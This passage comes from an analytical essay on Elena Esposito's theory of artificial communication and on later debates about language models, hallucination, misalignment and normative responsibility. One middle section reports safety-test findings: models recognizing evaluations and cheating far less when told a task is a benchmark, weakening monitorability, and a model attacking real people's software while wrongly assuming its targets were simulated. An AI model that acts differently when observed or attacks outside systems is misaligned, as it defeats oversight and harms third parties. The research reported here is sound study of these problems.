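These results also do not show that the players communicated with anything. A Go player could treat a program's winning percentages as measurements and learn from them as a geologist learns from rocks. In Luhmann's theory, the program would have to do more than provide information to count as a communication partner.

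### What programs register about people

Esposito writes that a learning algorithm "does not learn anything about the world, about the users", or about the matters it deals with, and "only learns about itself". She also describes the algorithm in an exchange as a participant without expectations. In Luhmann's theory this lack would be decisive, because the two partners, ego and alter, get out of their deadlock by forming expectations of each other.

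The claim about users is roughly true of AlphaGo, which had no information about who was playing. It was already doubtful for other programs in 2017, as a study Esposito cites shows. In that 2015 study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell had a program estimate people's personalities from what they had "liked" on Facebook. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgements. She mentions this as a case in which programs "seem to know the users better than their human partners" do. The program had certainly learned something about users, even if one denies that it understood them.

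Researchers have since looked for such information inside language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open model while it processed conversations. The classifiers could read the model's estimate of a user's age, gender, education and economic status from this activity. When the researchers altered the activity that represented one of these traits, the model's answers changed accordingly. The representation therefore affected the answers, which a mere trace of the conversation might not do.

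The evidence on expectations comes mostly from safety tests, in which the people interacting with the model are evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports evidence from this testing that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Researchers also study models' ability to recognize tests, which they call evaluation awareness, because evaluators learn little from a test if the model behaves differently whenever it recognizes one.

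A model can recognize a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's measurement of how often the two were linked. An investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly the readouts linked the sense of being tested to a concrete choice. The link was strong enough to count in 43 per cent of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

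In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the result very tentative. The sentence may have worked as a hint to behave well, without changing any expectation of being observed.

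A model's assumptions about the people it deals with can also be badly wrong. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Yet it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to what governed its behaviour, which is a reason for caution about all such evidence.

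None of these researchers discusses Luhmann, and the connection to double contingency is an inference. Evaluators design a test around what the model may do, including notice that it is being tested. The model's behaviour depends partly on whether it registers an evaluator. Each side's selections thus depend on assumptions about the other's, even if those assumptions can be wrong, as they often are between people. This comes closer to double contingency than the "virtual" form that Esposito found in search engines, where the people behind the links took no account of the user. Luhmann's further condition, that both sides know of their mutual dependence, remains unproven, because the experiments do not show whether a representation that changes behaviour amounts to knowledge.

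People's expectations of machines seem to have changed as well. In 2023, Heyselaar failed to reproduce the politeness towards desktop computers that Esposito had cited. Heyselaar's explanation is that people may treat a technology as a social partner only while it is new to them.

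## From the article to the book and the debate over language models

Esposito wrote her article five years before ChatGPT made conversations with a computer program commonplace. She has since applied its argument to language models, and she still holds that machines can take part in communication without being intelligent. But she now uses a different main example, and she takes a position on whether an algorithm can be a communication partner, which the article left open.

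### The 2022 book

Esposito dropped the question mark from the article's title gradually. Esposito (2021) left it out of the title of an essay in the Italian journal *aut aut*, *Dall'Intelligenza artificiale alla comunicazione artificiale* ("From artificial intelligence to artificial communication"). In May 2022 MIT Press published her book *Artificial Communication: How Algorithms Produce Social Intelligence*, which is free to read online. The book's title has no question mark either, but its first chapter is called "Artificial Communication? Algorithms as Interaction Partners". A Portuguese translation of the article came out the same year, and in its abstract Esposito (2022) still wrote that the concept of communication needs rethinking, "including (or not)" the possibility of communicating with algorithms. The book's title suggests that she thought such communication was possible, though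 she had not formally closed the question.

The chapter's new subtitle no longer mentions the production of contingency, a phrase that left unclear whose contingency Esposito meant. The book's abstract describes an algorithm as "completely controlled", although not by the processes of the human mind. In 2017 she had written about machines that are unpredictable in a controlled way. The two descriptions are compatible if "controlled" means that a program determines every step. But people may still be unable to predict or steer the result, and the difference between these two kinds of control matters for what she later says about the dangers of AI.

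The other chapters apply the idea to online lists, the visualization of texts, personalized recommendations, the "right to be forgotten" and algorithmic prediction. A chapter on photography suggests that people now seem to take pictures to escape the present rather than to preserve a memory.

D’Ambrosio (2023) reviewed the book favourably in *Intelligent or Communicative?* for the Los Angeles Review of Books. The review retells the PageRank example and the comparison with flight, which it extends to ethics. Programmers may be able to write rules for a dilemma such as who should get a ventilator. But most ethical problems are mundane, such as how to deal with a difficult boss, and depend on the details of the situation. D’Ambrosio thinks expecting flawless ethics from AI itself is as misguided as wanting an aeroplane with flapping wings.

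The review concludes that AI, "like most tools", can serve good or bad ends depending on who uses it. This gives up the distinctive part of Esposito's thesis, which is that people communicate with algorithms, as they do not with ordinary tools. Someone can agree with her that algorithms are not intelligent and still think of them as tools, because their lack of intelligence does not by itself show that they communicate.

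Philosophers also took up the idea. In *Dalla cognizione alla comunicazione*, Giustiniano (2022) used it to ask why digitization leads people to think that a radically new way of making sense of data has arrived, a question Esposito had asked about Big Data in 2017.

### Through Google, not with it

After ChatGPT became popular, Bocconi University quoted Esposito as saying that algorithms work "precisely because they no longer try to be intelligent". Two later articles explain what she thinks language models do instead.

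In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito (2025) uses her own article as an example. If it succeeds, each reader will use the text to produce their own information, depending on their history and interests, rather than end up thinking what she thinks. She concludes that an algorithm can be a communication partner if its contributions enable users to produce relevant information in the same way.

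This condition is weaker than the one Esposito set in 2017, which excluded watches by requiring double contingency. A watch also enables its owner to produce relevant information, such as that they are about to miss a train. Esposito adds that users must do this "by participating in the communication", but the dispute is over whether they are participating in communication.

In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), Esposito argues from the history of media. Without writing, people can talk only about what someone present knows. Writing and print removed this limit, but print also produced more books than anyone could read, so libraries developed catalogues. On her account, search engines automated the catalogue. Each link leads to a page that a person wrote, and the user communicates with that person: "One communicates through Google Search, not with Google Search." A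 language model instead composes an answer that often no person had formulated before. Esposito concludes that the user is then communicating with the AI system itself.

This reverses her treatment of Google, which in 2017 was the symbol of her approach. She wrote then that its algorithms apparently communicate with users, and that users could credit only the algorithm with the information they get. By 2026 she had moved Google Search from something people communicate with to something they communicate through. She already used this distinction in 2017, when she wrote that scholars who consult Luhmann's file box today communicate with him through the box.

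One strength of the new position is that it explains why people still use a search engine when they care who said something and in what words, as with a scientific paper or a poem. Esposito also points to how people assign blame. When Google gives a poor answer, they blame the sources or the person who typed the query, but when a language model does so, they say that it hallucinates. This evidence is not clear-cut, because the owner of a website that drops from the first page of results to the fifth will blame Google, not the other websites.

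The reversal also discounts the ranking of the results, which in 2017 made the algorithm more than a channel because nobody had written it, even though people wrote the pages in it. A personalized playlist likewise consists of songs by human musicians, so by the reasoning of 2026 a listener seems to communicate through the playlist and not with it. Many of the lists and recommendations in the 2022 book would then be media, not partners. Google's results now include both cases, since a user communicates with Google when she reads the AI-written summary at the top of the page and through Google when she clicks on a link below it.

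The 2026 article makes this case without the concept of double contingency. Esposito still describes communication as a relationship between black boxes, but she treats the language model as a partner because its answer is tailored to the request and no person composed it. A pocket calculator meets both conditions. If someone multiplies two long numbers, the answer fits her request exactly, and quite possibly nobody has worked it out before. The 2017 article could exclude the calculator on the same grounds as the watch, because every working calculator must show the same result. The later argument still needs contingency to exclude the calculator.

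Intention also remains a difficulty. In an undated interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, Esposito defined communication as receiving information while knowing that someone wanted to convey it. She can learn that the weather is fine by looking out of the window, but if her daughter tells her, she also learns that her daughter wanted to share it. By this definition a chatbot's remark about the weather is not communication, since she denies that the chatbot wants anything. The definition was meant for a general audience, but it reintroduces the intention she tried to remove from the concept in 2017.

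### Different partners for different purposes

Esposito also uses the history of media to classify the new programs. She compares a basic chatbot to someone in a face-to-face conversation, because it adapts its answers to the other person but can draw only on what it already has, its training data. Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and then writes an answer based on them. Her main example is the answer engine Perplexity, which she compares to an expert who consults a book before replying. Users can restrict its search to academic databases or news outlets and choose which language model it uses. She likens this to deciding whether to ask a doctor, a friend or a comedian, from whom people expect different degrees of accuracy.

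The comparison shifts attention from how intelligent a model is to what people want from it. It describes functions better than products because, as she notes, several chatbots now have retrieval built in, so the same program can resemble a friend in one exchange and a reference librarian in the next.

Esposito says that language models take advantage of the intelligence of the people who wrote their training data. In 2017 she called this relationship parasitic, but she meant it as a description of how algorithms work, not as a complaint about ownership. Nieto gives the relationship a political meaning in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*. The paper combines Esposito's concept with Karl Marx's idea that people remake nature through their activity and so put something of themselves into it. On this view, language models embody human communicative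 abilities and social relations. Nieto argues that under capitalism this turns into alienation, Marx's term for the condition in which people confront what they have made as something foreign to them. The argument needs only Esposito's claim that the intelligence in the models' answers comes from people, and does not require the model to be anyone's partner.

### Hallucination, misalignment and control

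Esposito argues that language models' failures follow from the way they communicate. A model hallucinates when it confidently presents something false, such as an academic paper that nobody wrote. Esposito argues that designers can reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them, because a model must respond to every request, even when the request is ambiguous or the data are insufficient. The model also has no access to the world beyond its data, and it cannot recognize that it is hallucinating because it does not understand what it produces.

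The obligation to respond explains less than she suggests. A model could meet it by saying "I don't know", so the obligation doesn't explain why the model invents a paper instead. She also treats models' lack of understanding as an established cause, which conflicts with the opening of the same article. There she calls the dispute over whether models understand insoluble for now, and says nobody can rule out that they have developed their own form of understanding.

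She also argues that more capable models do not hallucinate less, citing studies from 2025 in which models that reason at length hallucinated more than earlier ones. In her terms, such models become increasingly closed and insist on their own line of argument. The models studied have since been replaced, so the evidence cannot establish a lasting trend. Her remedy, which does not depend on the trend, is to restrict the sources a model searches. Someone with a medical question can limit the search to PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the discussion site Reddit. This reduces errors that come from poor sources, though a model can still misreport a good one.

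Misalignment means that a system carries out a task in a way its user did not intend or would not approve. In Esposito's example, someone asks for a way to reduce workplace injuries drastically, and the system suggests closing all the factories for good. Esposito traces such failures to three kinds of human guidance that may conflict: the training data people write, the prompts they write, and the fine-tuning they do to adjust the model's behaviour to suit particular values. Fine-tuning for racial balance, for instance, once led Google's image generator to produce dark-skinned Nazi officials. She argues that nobody can fully coordinate the three in advance without damaging the flexibility that makes the systems useful.

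This is a good account of the Nazi images, in which one sensible instruction overrode historical fact. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because Esposito adds that a system cannot know whether its solution is morally or legally unacceptable. In the replays of its July 2026 attack, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even though it could label the attack as harmful.

Esposito considers fears of an alien mind or of rebelling machines groundless, because machines do not think and so have no desires. She takes other problems seriously, including bias, faked images, malicious use and the difficulty of controlling results that people often cannot understand. She told the Fondazione Bassetti that misalignment is the fundamental problem with AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. An agent can follow its instructions and still may reach the goal in a way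 nobody wanted.

Even if a program has no desires, people can lose control of it for other reasons. It can take thousands of harmful steps before anyone notices, and people who have come to depend on it may struggle to stop it. The book's phrase "completely controlled" doesn't address these risks, because it refers to control by the program, not by its users.

Esposito expects much of the remedy to come from better communication. In the Fondazione Bassetti interview she cites prompt engineering, or writing instructions for a model. Good prompt engineers state their assumptions and divide a question into parts, which they can do without knowing how the model works. Esposito also expects machines to get better at explaining themselves to people, the aim of explainable AI.

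### Explanations as communication

Systems theory had already reached that field. In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), the legal scholar Keenan and the computer scientist Sokol used Luhmann and Esposito to criticize how researchers design explanations of automated decisions. One popular type, the counterfactual, describes what would have changed the outcome. For example, a rejected applicant might learn from a bank's program that she would have got the loan if her income had been 5,000 euros higher. The applicant may instead want to know whether the bank had the right figure for her income, or whether her short-term contract counted against her.

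In Luhmann's theory, recipients produce their own information. Keenan and Sokol infer from this that no single explanation, however well designed, can satisfy everyone, and that people need to be able to question the system. In their view, an explanation succeeds if its recipient can accept or reject it with enough confidence for the situation, even without perfect understanding.

They also apply Luhmann's idea of second-order observation. The bank's program classifies the applicant, a second program reports how the first did so, and the applicant assesses the report. Her assessment also depends on the social system in which she makes it. In science the question is whether a statement is true, and in law it is whether an act is legal, so an explanation that satisfies a statistician may be useless to a judge.

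A system that lets users ask questions can still give wrong answers. Keenan and Sokol warn that many explanation programs build a separate model of the original model, and that the resulting explanation can look plausible without being accurate. A chatbot that politely answers follow-up questions might make such an explanation more persuasive but no more accurate.

Keenan and Sokol's statement that "technology does not communicate" appears to contradict Esposito, but it does not rule out a computer being a partner in the sense in which a person can be. They place computers in the environment of communication, along with everything else that makes it possible, and they say the same about people, as Luhmann did. "Partner" is therefore a loose word in this theory, even for human beings.

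### Correctness and responsibility

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, raises a more serious objection, which concerns norms. He praises Esposito's work as the insight on which his own account most directly depends. But he argues that her theory explains only how a machine's output enters communication, and not why people treat only some outputs as correct, justified or accountable. He says Esposito inherited this gap from Luhmann, who in his view set norms aside as an explanation.

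Fenoglio fills the gap with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. If a colleague says that the train leaves at nine, she commits herself to the claim. Others may ask how she knows, rely on what she said and blame her if they miss the train. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, it commits itself to nothing. Fenoglio calls this communication asymmetric, because only the people involved judge whether an output is correct, answer for it and decide what it counts for. On this view, hallucination is fluent text without any entitlement behind it, rather than a failure of reasoning. Alignment means building constraints into human institutions, since a machine that holds no position in a normative practice cannot bear responsibility.

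The objection identifies a real omission in Esposito's article. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a passenger a refund, Esposito can explain how the passenger understood the message and acted on it, but her definitions do not determine whether the airline owes the money.

Luhmann had more to say about norms than Fenoglio allows. In his sociology of law, a norm is an expectation that people maintain even after it has been disappointed. A passenger who responds to the false promise by checking the chatbot's answers in future has learned from her disappointment. If she insists on the refund, she is treating her expectation as a norm, and a court may support her. Luhmann's account describes how a society comes to hold someone accountable, but Fenoglio does need something like Brandom's theory to judge whether the court was right.

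Fenoglio's own view is hard to test. He says the asymmetry holds however capable models become, because responsibility depends on a position within a practice and no behaviour can prove that someone holds such a position. This protects his theory from the kind of evidence that challenged Esposito's claims about machines. It also means the boundary could move if institutions changed, and he leaves open whether future arrangements could give artificial systems such a position. His claim that only the receiver enforces correctness also needs some qualification, because software can already test code written by a model and reject it before any person sees it, although people decided what the test should check.

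Fenoglio states Esposito's position more confidently than Esposito did in her 2017 article. Fenoglio credits her with showing that algorithms can participate in communication, and with an account of algorithmic contingency that is sufficient for people to take up the results. In the article, Esposito called this contingency virtual, wrote that the algorithm "inevitably does not know contingency", and left the main question undecided. Fenoglio's summary fits her statements of 2025 and 2026 much better.

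### The 2026 Balzan Prize

The International Balzan Foundation announced on 7 September 2026, in *The 2026 Balzan Prizewinners*, that Esposito had won that year's prize for the social science of digital technology. The prize is worth 750,000 Swiss francs, half of which must go to research projects by young scholars. The foundation scheduled the ceremony for 19 November in Rome.

In its citation, on the page *Elena Esposito*, the International Balzan Foundation names the concept of artificial communication and credits her with showing that "algorithms can participate in social exchange in the absence of understanding". Like Fenoglio in his summary, the foundation treats as settled a question she left open in 2017. It is more cautious about the concept's influence, saying that her framework "could transform" the way social scientists study AI. It also honours her empirical research on algorithmic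 prediction in finance, medicine and public policy. Much of that research could remain valid even if sociologists decided that algorithms are not communication partners, because a prediction can change what a doctor or an investor does either way.
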